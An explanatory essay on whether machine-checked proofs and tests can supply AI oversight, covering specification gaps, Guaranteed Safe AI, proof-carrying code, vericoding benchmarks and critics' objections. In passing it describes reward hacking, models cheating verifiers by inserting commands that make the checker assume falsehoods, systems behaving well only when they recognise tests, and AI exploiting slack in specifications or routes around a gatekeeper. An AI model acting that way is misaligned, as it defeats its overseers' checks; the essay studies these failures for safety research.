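# Whether mechanically checkable tasks cover the oversight that AI alignment needs

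## What mechanical checking means and what overseers need to know

Oversight of an AI system means judging what it produces or does, then rewarding, correcting, allowing or stopping it. For some tasks, a computer can evaluate the output. Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks proofs written by people or AI systems), accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. A test suite runs a program on prepared inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A task is mechanically checkable when a fixed procedure can mark answers right or wrong without using judgement or trusting whoever wrote them. People who worry about advanced AI care most about not having to trust the author, because a valid proof stays valid even if a deceptive system wrote it.

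Some researchers expect mechanical checks to provide most of the oversight of advanced AI, because AI systems keep getting better at writing proofs and programs while the checkers still take little compute to run. Others think the questions that matter (what people intend, what they value, what follows years later, what to do next) are hard to check this way. Some of this disagreement is substantive, and some comes from loose use of the words "check" and "cover".

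### The three parts of a checked claim

A checked claim has three parts: a specification, a checker, and a link. The specification states precisely what an answer must satisfy, and the checker is the procedure that compares the answer with it. The link is whatever reason people have to believe that an answer meeting the specification is one they would want. The specification gap is any difference between what the specification requires and what people want.

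Checkers can be extremely reliable. According to its language reference, Lean has a minimal kernel that only checks finished proofs. The complex tools that search for proofs are outside the kernel, so a bug in one of them cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. Someone who receives a very long proof from an AI system therefore needs to trust only this small program, regardless of how the proof was produced.

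The same reference describes a stricter procedure for cases where a proof's author may be hostile, including proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes, and "unaligned AI". A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A tool called Comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, replays it outside with the kernel or a separate checker, and confirms that the theorem proved matches the trusted statement. According to the Lean reference, this check is meaningful if the trusted statement is correct, but the procedure cannot establish that it is.

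For decades, engineers have called the two sides of this split verification and validation, and mechanical checking is verification. In NASA's *IV&V Overview*, verification answers "Are we building the product right?" and validation answers "Are we building the right product?" (GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits a 1984 version of the pair to the software engineer Barry Boehm.)

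A verifier can't detect that a contract misstates the requirement, because it works from the contract and never receives the requirement. The benchmark in *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) includes small programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its contract. In 182 of the Dafny items, the contract and the plain-English requirement disagree. For instance, one requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but a wrong index in the contract describes removing the last element. All 182 items pass verification. They were chosen for that property, so the number doesn't indicate how often real specifications are wrong.

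*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can tell whether a specification is correct. Its example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person wants 1, 2, 3, 4, while another wants 1, 3, 4, with every copy of the repeated item removed. Both can write a precise specification, but only the person who made the request knows which one fits.

### A sorting program and a waiting list

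Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. Amster and colleagues point out that a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification. An empty list has nothing out of order, so the program provably meets the specification for every possible input.

The repair is a second clause. A course text from Pomona College defines a sorting algorithm as a function *f* such that, for every list *l*,

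Permutation(*l*, *f*(*l*)) ∧ Sorted(*f*(*l*)).

A specification for sorting must require the output to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input, with the same number of copies of each item. The quicksort *Case Study* in the tutorial for F\*, a programming language built for proofs, requires only that the output have the same members as the input, which it notes is a bit weak when items repeat. Given 2, 2, 1, a program could return 1, 2 and pass. If the specification also counts copies, only one output can satisfy it for any given list of numbers.

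People do miss such holes. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". An empty list satisfied it too, and an automated test, which tries a specification against known answers and deliberately altered ones, exposed the fault. Specifications also err by being too strict. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) illustrates this with binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list: one faulty specification rejects valid lists that contain repeated values, and another rejects the correct answer when the item is absent. (Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it accepts correct behaviour and "complete" if it rejects incorrect behaviour. *Verus-SpecGym* uses the two words the other way round, so "too strict" and "too loose" are safer.)

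An automated search can also fail to prove that two formal specifications are equivalent. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) reports such a failure on a task that combines sorting with removing duplicates, where a generated specification and the reference describe the same output in different vocabulary.

People recognise all these faults once somebody points them out, but they may disagree about whether a hospital waiting list is in the wrong order. UT Austin's *specifications for a sorting program* takes as given a relation, "comes before", that orders the keys by which the program sorts. This is fine for numbers, but for patients somebody has to choose whether to sort by arrival, urgency or prognosis. Three programs, one for each choice, can all be proved correct and still put different people at the front of the queue. A test can establish whether a program sorts by urgency, but no test can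 establish whether urgency is the right criterion.

The hospital could sensibly adopt a goal, such as the fewest deaths among waiting patients, and use its records to see which ordering best meets it. But it could not use those records to decide whether that is the right goal, or how to weigh deaths against pain, disability and fairness to those who have waited longest, just as it could not use them to decide the ordering before it had a goal.

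### Kinds of check, from strongest to weakest

Checks differ in how much people still have to trust after an answer passes.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The answer meets the specification on every possible input | The specification and a small kernel |
| Exhaustive test | The same, where the inputs are few enough to try them all | The specification and the software that runs the tests |
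| Sampled tests | The program gives correct results on the inputs tried | The above, and the behaviour on all other inputs |
| Answer key | The final answer matches a stored one | The key, and the method behind the answer |
| Scoring by another model | A model rated the answer highly | The model's judgement and its resistance to manipulation |
| Expert opinion | A qualified person rated the answer highly | That person's judgement, attention and honesty |

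Testing every possible input is as good as a proof, but it is seldom possible. A computer can quickly try all 65,536 inputs to a function of two 8-bit numbers, but a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, which is too many to try. Runtime checks, which Lahiri places between sampled tests and proofs, apply the specification every time the program runs in real use. They cover every case that arises, but they catch an error only as it happens.

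Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks become easy to check only after someone does work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a test suite. A competition problem is easy to mark with the key in hand, but an unsolved problem has no key. A proof checker doesn't need one, which is why proof appeals so much to people thinking about systems that may become more capable than their overseers.

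Scoring by another model depends on judgement and trust, so it is not a mechanical check, though people tend to treat it as one because it runs automatically. Amster and colleagues gave a model a requirement and a formal statement and asked whether the two matched. The model scored 79.6 to 84.0 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfection 100.

The order of the bottom two rows is debatable. A model is faster and more consistent in some respects, but experts still do better on harder judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. It estimated expert accuracy at 77%, while the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

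### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Tasks can also be sorted by how well people can judge the results. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, builds on the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

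Many fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. Hardly anyone can state precisely what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet nearly everyone can recognise one. The worrying tasks are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is also systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give it up. Polling more physicists in 1880 would not have helped, because extra reviewers cancel out random errors but not errors they all share.

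*TASTE* measures how much experts agree when judging AI safety research, the field that most concerns this dispute. Baig and colleagues had ten safety researchers rate model-written proposals. At first the researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, which is about chance. Agreement rose to 68%, on just 65 comparisons, after pairs of researchers discussed their differences and the team kept only judgements held with strong confidence. The 77% estimate for experts comes from further selecting comparisons with a clear gap in score. The researchers' judgements therefore share some signal, but extracting it takes work. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because nobody knows which proposals would have turned out well.

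A task can be called "crisp" without being "mechanically checkable", although the terms are close in meaning and writers often swap them. Bowkis and colleagues class writing code for an experiment as crisp. But experiments, unlike programming competition problems, usually come without a test suite, so someone has to decide what correct behaviour would be. Bowkis and colleagues concede that tasks which look crisp contain many judgement calls. In automated red teaming, where one AI system probes another for bad behaviour, a person or an AI system must choose which behaviours to look for, build the setting, interpret the transcript and decide how to present the result.

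### What overseers use judgements for

Mechanical checks already help most in training. In reinforcement learning, a system produces many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever earns reward. Wei argues that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to build a training environment, and derives from this a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training is easier when checks are fast, run in parallel, have little noise and allow graded scores. The problem is reward hacking, where a system satisfies the check without doing what the check was meant to ensure, as with the program that returns an empty list, which would receive full reward.

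Overseers also have to accept or reject finished work, and the volume of work makes this hard. Lahiri describes developers who accept AI-written code with little or no review, and argues that formal specifications then become the only scalable way to check whether the code does what the user meant.

Deciding whether to let an agent take an action, such as moving money or changing a server, is harder because the decision must come before the consequences. Guaranteed Safe AI proposals would require a proof of safety first, which depends on a mathematical description of what the action will do to the world. Even after the action, there may be no mechanical way to check whether it was safe. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike gives the example of deciding whether an agent harmed a person somewhere in a long series of actions. That question has a true answer,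 but usually nobody knows it, and he would not want to find out by letting the events play out.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the decision to release a model as based on an overall safety assessment, which is a calibrated estimate, from all the evidence, of how likely the system is to be misaligned. Developers cannot test a powerful model by putting it where it could do serious damage, so they measure proxies, such as scores on honesty tests or signals from inside the network. The measuring can be mechanical, but developers must then judge how much the proxies reveal about whether the model is misaligned. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes verifying an output from verifying the process that produced it, and a release decision depends on both.

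Finally, people act on a model's advice. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, while finding out whether it benefits a population would take years. Strategic advice is in one respect harder to check, because a diet trial can have a control group, but a government or laboratory that follows one plan never observes the result of the plan it turned down.

### Three readings of "cover"

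The claim that mechanically checkable tasks will cover oversight may mean that they make up most of the judgements by number. This reading is the easiest to defend, because an AI laboratory may run thousands of tests for every decision about release and, if Wei is right, training will keep shifting AI work towards tasks that tests can score.

Weighting each judgement by the harm a mistake would cause gives a very different measure of how much mechanical checks cover. Bowkis and colleagues observe that in most fields later work exposes earlier mistakes, whereas an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead to a misaligned system being deployed before anyone notices the error. Checks could handle 99% of judgements and still leave most of the danger in place if the remaining 1% includes the release decisions. But if the worst outcomes depend on a few well-defined actions, such as accessing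 a weapons system, checks on those actions could cover a larger share of the danger than of the judgements.

The most ambitious reading is that every task becomes checkable once somebody splits it into small enough parts. Splitting underlies much of scalable oversight, the family of methods that let weaker overseers judge stronger systems. Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the parts to stay fuzzy. In a safety assessment, for example, a person might still have to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next model is scheming. They still consider splitting useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say that how far this holds for alignment research is an open question. The waiting list task splits easily into choosing a key and ordering patients by it. A proof can show that the program orders patients by the chosen key, but choosing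 the key is as hard as it was before the split.

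## The case for machine-checked proof as the basis of oversight

Some researchers want to base most oversight of advanced AI on machine-checked proof. An AI system would have to supply a mathematical proof with each program it writes or action it proposes, and a small trusted program would check the proof before the program ran or the action was taken. Nobody would need to understand the AI system or trust what it says about itself. The modest version of the plan uses proofs to verify the theorems and programs that AI systems write. The ambitious version also uses them to limit the harm an AI system can do in the world.

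### Why a weak checker can oversee a strong prover

Both versions depend on proofs being far easier to check than to find. Suppose a proof has 20 lines and ten moves are possible at each line. A blind search has 10²⁰ candidates to try, but a checker given the right one has only 20 steps to go through. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a manifesto by a physicist and an AI safety researcher, describes a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. The checker's running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof, while the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length.

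Proponents of machine-checked proof infer that a simple checker can oversee a prover far more capable than the people who run it. A clever system might talk a human reviewer into accepting a bad argument, and might succeed more often as it got cleverer, but it cannot talk a proof checker into accepting one. A more intelligent system can prove true statements faster, but "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood".

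The checker has to be correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in Lean let every stable version up to 4.33.1 accept a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. Version 4.34.0-rc1 includes a fix. But a bug like this can be fixed in one place, and anyone can then recheck old proofs with the corrected checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro also give a reason to expect AI systems to become good at finding proofs, which is harder than checking them. They regard it as a search problem, like chess and Go, where machine learning has already beaten exhaustive search. Splitting a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. If a proof of length 2*n* requires a search through 2²ⁿ candidates, two halves of length *n* require only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For *n* = 20, that is about 2 million candidates instead of 1.1 trillion. The difficult part is finding a good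 place to split, and they think language models may be good at it because these models can plan a proof from the top down, as people do.

A proof checker is also useful in training because it needs no answer key. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a training loop that builds on earlier work by Christian Szegedy, a co-author of the paper. One model translates ordinary mathematical writing into formal statements and another tries to prove them. Successful proofs train the proving model, and a proven statement that turns out to be as useful as its informal original also trains the translator. The paper adds that the proving model could learn from mathematics and computer science alone and interact only with a theorem prover, so it would know little about the outside world and have few opportunities to seek power in it.

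### Outputs that carry their own proofs

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in his 1998 thesis. The code comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the recipient checks the proof before running the code. Early uses covered simple properties such as type safety, which rules out mixing up different kinds of data. Tegmark and Omohundro think machine learning can now extend the method much further, because it can find proofs too complex for people to write.

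The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a prototype coding assistant that sends a proof with its suggestions. The user picks a safety property, and the tool finds every function call that could violate it and generates a condition that the language model must prove before making the call. The user never has to write formal logic. In a case study in Dafny, the model produced code that provably avoided path traversal, a weakness that lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. It did this in one attempt, using 3,350 tokens (the chunks of text that language models process). The proof rules out one kind of attack, but the code could still do the wrong job.

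Szegedy wants something similar for AI outputs generally. In TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), a podcast recorded when he was chief scientist of Morph Labs, he contrasts the informal reasoning of current language models, which is open to error and subversion, with formal reasoning that a machine can verify. Morph Labs calls the safety version of this idea "trustless alignment". In a passage the newsletter quotes, the company promises AI systems whose safety "doesn't depend on faith in their training process or architecture", because people can validate every output independently.

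The newsletter's author replies that this is boxing, meaning policing the boundary between an AI system and the world, whereas an aligned system would not need policing. The author wonders whether anyone outside the field would care about the difference. The difference matters in practice because many programs can satisfy the same specification, and the AI system chooses which one to hand over. If its goals are bad, it can use anything the specification leaves open. Boxing also works only if every route to the outside goes through the checker.

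### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the checker into physical devices. Their proposal includes provably compliant hardware, which meets a formal specification and does not operate otherwise. A chip of this kind would run only code that carries a valid proof, and a plane would not fly into a building. Under "provable contracts", secure hardware would check each of a device's actions against formal rules before it happens. Other contracts would set how people can change the rules, for instance by specifying a voting procedure.

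They illustrate the scheme with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA and releases it from drones. Under their proposal, the design software would not produce a virus without a proof that it was safe, data centres would not run uncertified AI programs, and neither DNA synthesisers nor the drones' control systems would operate without a proof. The attack fails if any of these checks holds. To stop people from tampering with the devices, sensors would detect an intrusion and erase the cryptographic keys.

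The neural networks behind today's AI systems look far too messy inside to verify, so they fit badly into this plan. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this and predict, in their word "controversially", that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. They argue that networks are exceptionally good at learning, but that after training, ordinary software could do the same work as efficiently. An AI system could write that software directly, or researchers could extract it from the trained network through mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a network has learned to perform.

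They admit that this may come too late. A system might need human-level intelligence to turn its own know-how into code, in which case the safe method would arrive only after the dangerous systems. In the recorded talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark has since suggested that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as the network becomes more intelligent. If so, more capable systems might be easier to control.

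People would still write the specifications, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easy requirements that matter, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and postponing harder ones such as "don't drive humanity extinct". Their claim that the code preventing an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years suggests that there are many easy targets.

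Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) in their subtitle. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may well find it. But a system can be safe even when people lack a proof, because a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find. Tegmark and Omohundro allow for this, and reply that people would then have to act on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. That is a strong reason to want proofs where people can get them, but weaker support for the claim that no other approach could work.

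### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues develop the ambitious version in the most detail. They want AI developers to show in advance that a system is safe enough, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must, and they don't think testing can show this. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers, for example, may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. An AI system that can recognise a test is even harder to assess, because it may behave well only during tests.

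Their alternative, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Given the present state of the world and an action, it returns the possible next states with their probabilities, or several sets of probabilities where people are too unsure to name one. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to handle human behaviour in the same way, because they doubt anyone can model it both accurately and intelligibly. The model would list a range of things that each person might do, and the verifier would have to establish safety for all of them. The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide, from no world model at all, through simulators that nobody can interpret, to models that experts have fully audited and models that provably agree with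 the laws of physics.

The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm, to each pairing of an AI system with a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition under which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. For example, a doctor who gives the wrong drug causes harm if the patient ends up worse off than the default and the right drug would have left the patient better off. Someone still has to set the default and score the outcomes, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that applying the definition in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge". They would ideally leave the acceptable level of risk to collective deliberation.

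The verifier connects the two by establishing how well the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right. The paper's scale for verifiers runs from no guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to a proof short enough for people to read. The second-highest level is a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of harm under the model cannot exceed the figure that the verifier gives. If *π* is the AI system's policy (its rule for choosing actions), *m* is the world model and *δ* is the highest acceptable risk, the verifier must establish that

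P(harm | *π*, *m*) ≤ *δ*

for every set of probabilities that *m* allows. A gatekeeper enforces the requirement by blocking any output or action that lacks such a guarantee. It doesn't matter how developers trained the AI system or whether anyone can interpret it. A British research programme, Safeguarded AI, is trying to build gatekeepers of this kind.

The guarantee is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this: if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a system that provably meets its specification under the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least

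(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

Suppose an AI system controls the valves of a water plant and takes 1,000 actions between reviews. The verifier has proved that, under its model of the plant, the chance of a dangerous release during that period is at most 1 in 10,000. Engineers believe that the model is wrong with probability at most one in a million per action. The chance that it holds for all 1,000 actions is then at least (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.999, so errors in the model could add up to about 0.001 to the risk. The total risk is at most about 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011, or 1 in 900, and ten elevenths of that comes from possible errors in the model. If the engineers can only bound the error rate at one in a thousand per action, the chance that the model holds throughout could be as low as 37%, and the proof gives little assurance.

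Shorter runs help, since the same poor model has a 99% chance of holding over ten actions. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. They would also monitor the system for signs that the world model is wrong and keep a trustworthy backup for cases where switching off the controller would be dangerous, as in a moving car.

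None of this supplies *ε*, which people have to estimate from data and experience. Critics such as Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubt that anyone can write adequate models and specifications for the cases that matter most. One of the two main replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that the frightening scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans reliably, which they could do only if the world were predictable enough to model. This seems to me the weaker reply, because a network may predict the world well without containing a model that people can read and audit, and the aim is to have a model they can audit.

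The other, more convincing reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model they are at least written down. Regulators and outsiders can then read and challenge them. Rival countries could also check each other's systems against a shared specification without trusting each other, much as parties to nuclear treaties rely on verification.

### How fast the supply of proofs has grown

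Machine-checked proof long took too much work to serve as a basis for oversight. Tegmark and Omohundro say it took "gargantuan effort" to write and verify seL4, the core of an operating system. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs, most clearly in mathematics. In 2020 an OpenAI model proved 56.5% of the theorems in a Metamath test, and in 2022 a Meta system reached 82.6%. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score on miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 50% in mid-2024 to 99.6% in August 2025.

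Vericoding means having an AI system write a program from a formal specification, together with a proof that the program meets it. One study tested nine models on this in three languages. Each model had five attempts at most tasks and saw the checker's error messages between attempts.

| Language | Tasks | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
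| Dafny | 2,334 | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,166 | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 2,361 | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The figures of 82%, 44% and 27% in Tegmark's talk pool the successes of all nine models, so someone using a single model should expect lower numbers. His other headline figure, a rise from 68% to 96% in about a year, is for the easier task of verifying an existing program, and it compares one model in June 2024 with the pooled models of 2025. The best single model in 2025 scored 89%, still a large improvement.

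The tasks were small, with typical solutions under 100 lines. On arithmetic with very large numbers, even the pooled models solved only 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus. Bursuc and colleagues also had to screen for cheating by the models, such as inserting a command that makes the checker assume a falsehood. About a quarter of the successes they inspected by hand had weak or badly translated specifications. These scores come from mid-2025 models, but the benchmark has stayed in use. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis from May 2026, uses it as its main broad test.

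The largest single proof came in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that its Claude models took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any integer *n* above 2. Dozens of agents worked in parallel and produced about six billion tokens. The proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and runs to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main community library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved.

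Anthropic says the agents worked "largely autonomously", but they followed a published proof and a researcher occasionally told them what to do next. Their early attempts broke down until staff moved the project to a platform that tracked which theorems remained to be proved. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads a multi-year effort to formalise the same theorem, confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. He also told The Next Web, in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

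The proof is interesting for oversight because people had to trust so little. When Andrew Wiles first announced a proof in 1993, expert reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and he needed about a year to repair it. Nobody has to read Claude's 13 million lines for gaps. The theorem fits on one line, Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it, and a comparator confirmed that Claude had proved that statement. Few things people want from AI systems have a specification so short and widely agreed.

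AI systems have also proved new results. Quartz (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years, and that OpenAI had published complete Lean proofs of all ten. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model produced the mathematical arguments, while company staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. OpenAI takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness, but holds that claiming human authorship of a proof that an AI system generated entirely would misrepresent how it was produced.

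Checking a proof doesn't show whether the result is new or interesting. When Claude found a new result related to the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic produced a Lean proof that passed the comparator, and two of its mathematicians separately studied how the work related to earlier research. Claude had searched 54 papers for an earlier version of the result and recommended that a human number theorist check its findings.

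### Verified outputs and verified behaviour

All of these successes support the modest claim, that people can verify what AI systems write. The ambitious claim also requires a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without one, a verifier can only establish how an AI system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas people usually care about the outcomes that follow from those outputs. For example, a proof that an AI system will not injure anyone has to include people and what might injure them, which a proof that a program sorts a list does not.

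Some advocates of formal methods make only modest claims for them. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel calls his approach "scalable formal oversight" and says he works on it because it solves some of AI's safety problems, though not all, and because he knows of no better solution to the ones it does solve. Bursuc and colleagues likewise present vericoding as a way to get correct code. Szegedy's trustless alignment goes further, since it would make an AI system's safety depend on validating its outputs. But this does not by itself provide a way to validate an output whose effects depend on the world.

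Dalrymple and colleagues claim that people can bound an AI system's harm in the world, and they think such guarantees may be necessary for the most dangerous systems. They call their approach one part of a portfolio that includes testing and interpretability, and they accept that other routes to a quantitative guarantee may exist. Tegmark and Omohundro make the strongest claim, that proof is the only path, although both co-wrote the more cautious Dalrymple paper a year later.

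Faster proof-writing helps with the verifier, one of the ambitious claim's three parts, but much less with the other two, the world model and the specification. The difficulty of those two parts varies widely across the paper's examples. For translating a program from C to Rust, the specification is roughly that the new program behaves like the old one and has none of a list of security flaws, and the world model needs only the permitted inputs and the attacker's powers. A medical adviser requires a model of the human body. The most ambitious example, an AI system that designs climate interventions, requires a climate model good enough to prove that the interventions will stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems.

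## The objection that the world and the goal cannot be written down

The plan to prove AI systems safe in the world needs a world model and a safety specification, and critics doubt that anyone can write either one for the cases that matter. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof shows what follows from a set of symbols and rules. People can prove things about a program because it consists of symbols and rules, he argued, but physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to derive what a drone or a virus will do. Even with such a set, a prover would need accurate data on the initial state of the world.

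One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the landing software. They proved nothing about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor in the computer failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk of failure to software, and about half of all Mars missions have failed. If both figures hold, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to roughly 40%.

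Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson thinks that to prove a DNA sequence harmless, people would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a team at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one cell, made of two billion atoms, and they chose an unusually simple cell to make this feasible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data are also hard to get. In 2024 Google researchers finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, the data for a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes.

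Dickson concluded that people will get, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of AI behaviour over short periods. He also expected AI to help with proofs well before it helped with models of the world. The large gains since then have come in mathematics and software, where the rules are complete from the start.

### Where the difficulty goes

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, says he likes formal verification but objects to what people claim for it. A verifier can prove that an AI system is safe according to a world model, but somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, so he thinks verification only moves the problem. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

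He also says that even a small language model has far too many weights to verify. Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI mostly agree, so they put a gatekeeper between the network and the world and verify the network's outputs.

Hatfield-Dodds's main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesisers. He says that proving a sequence is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

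Steve Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark never proposed a machine that works out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and sign them cryptographically, and the synthesiser would provably refuse anything unsigned. This requires no model of the human body. Their manifesto did suggest the more ambitious goal, since it also called for design software to prove that its products were safe for people. The narrower proposal is far more plausible, but the proof would show only that the machine follows the list. The board must still decide which sequences belong on it, with the same incomplete knowledge of biology that everyone else has.

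Harm is hard to define even when everything involved is software. One programmer who favours proof-carrying code asked how anyone would prove that a program never sends a series of ordinary requests that triggers an undiscovered bug in someone else's database server. People can prove that a program does its own job and resists attack, but to prove that it damages nothing else, they would have to describe every system it might touch, including the bugs nobody has found.

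### Bounds in place of predictions

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, answered the critics by separating accuracy from exactness. A world model doesn't have to predict what will happen. It has to supply a set of outcomes that is certain to include what will happen, which engineers call a sound over-approximation. Let *R* be the set of states that could really follow an action, *M* the set that the model allows, and *S* the set of safe states. Then

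if *R* ⊆ *M* and *M* ⊆ *S*, then *R* ⊆ *S*.

The verifier only has to show that everything in *M* is safe, and *M* can be simple even when *R* is very complicated.

Suppose an AI system heats a chemical tank that must stay below 50 degrees. Each burst of heat adds between 3 and 5 degrees, but the engineers are unsure of the chemistry, so they use a model in which a burst adds anything from 0 to 8. At 41 degrees the model's worst case is 49, so the gatekeeper allows a burst. At 44 the worst case is 52, so the gatekeeper refuses, although the tank could not have passed 49. This caution reduces performance somewhat. But if an impurity can make a burst add 12 degrees, the gatekeeper will allow a burst at 41 that takes the tank to 53, even though the proof is valid for the model.

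Cautious bounds also widen with time. Six bursts starting from 10 degrees bring the real tank to between 28 and 40, but the model's upper bound is 58, so the gatekeeper cannot approve all six as one plan. Hatfield-Dodds does not believe people will find bounds for important cases that are both sound and tight enough to be useful.

Ammann's remedy, like the original paper's, is to verify short stretches of operation, with a trusted backup controller and a monitor that checks for errors in the model. In one design she describes, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still return the system to safety after the next couple of steps. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over.

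Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring, but says that it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. That is a little hasty, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is. However, monitoring has to detect the error in time, and in the tank the first sign of the impurity could be the reading of 53.

Omohundro is more optimistic about the models themselves. He argues that physicists have a complete theory of everything that happens at everyday energies, and that engineers have built reliable approximations on top of it. People can also prove limits on a system's long-term behavior without simulating each moment. A weight on a frictionless spring keeps the same total energy, so it never swings beyond a fixed distance. Others in the exchange replied that the approximations are local and depend heavily on experiment, and that nobody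 could work out from the basic equations alone how water freezes under pressure.

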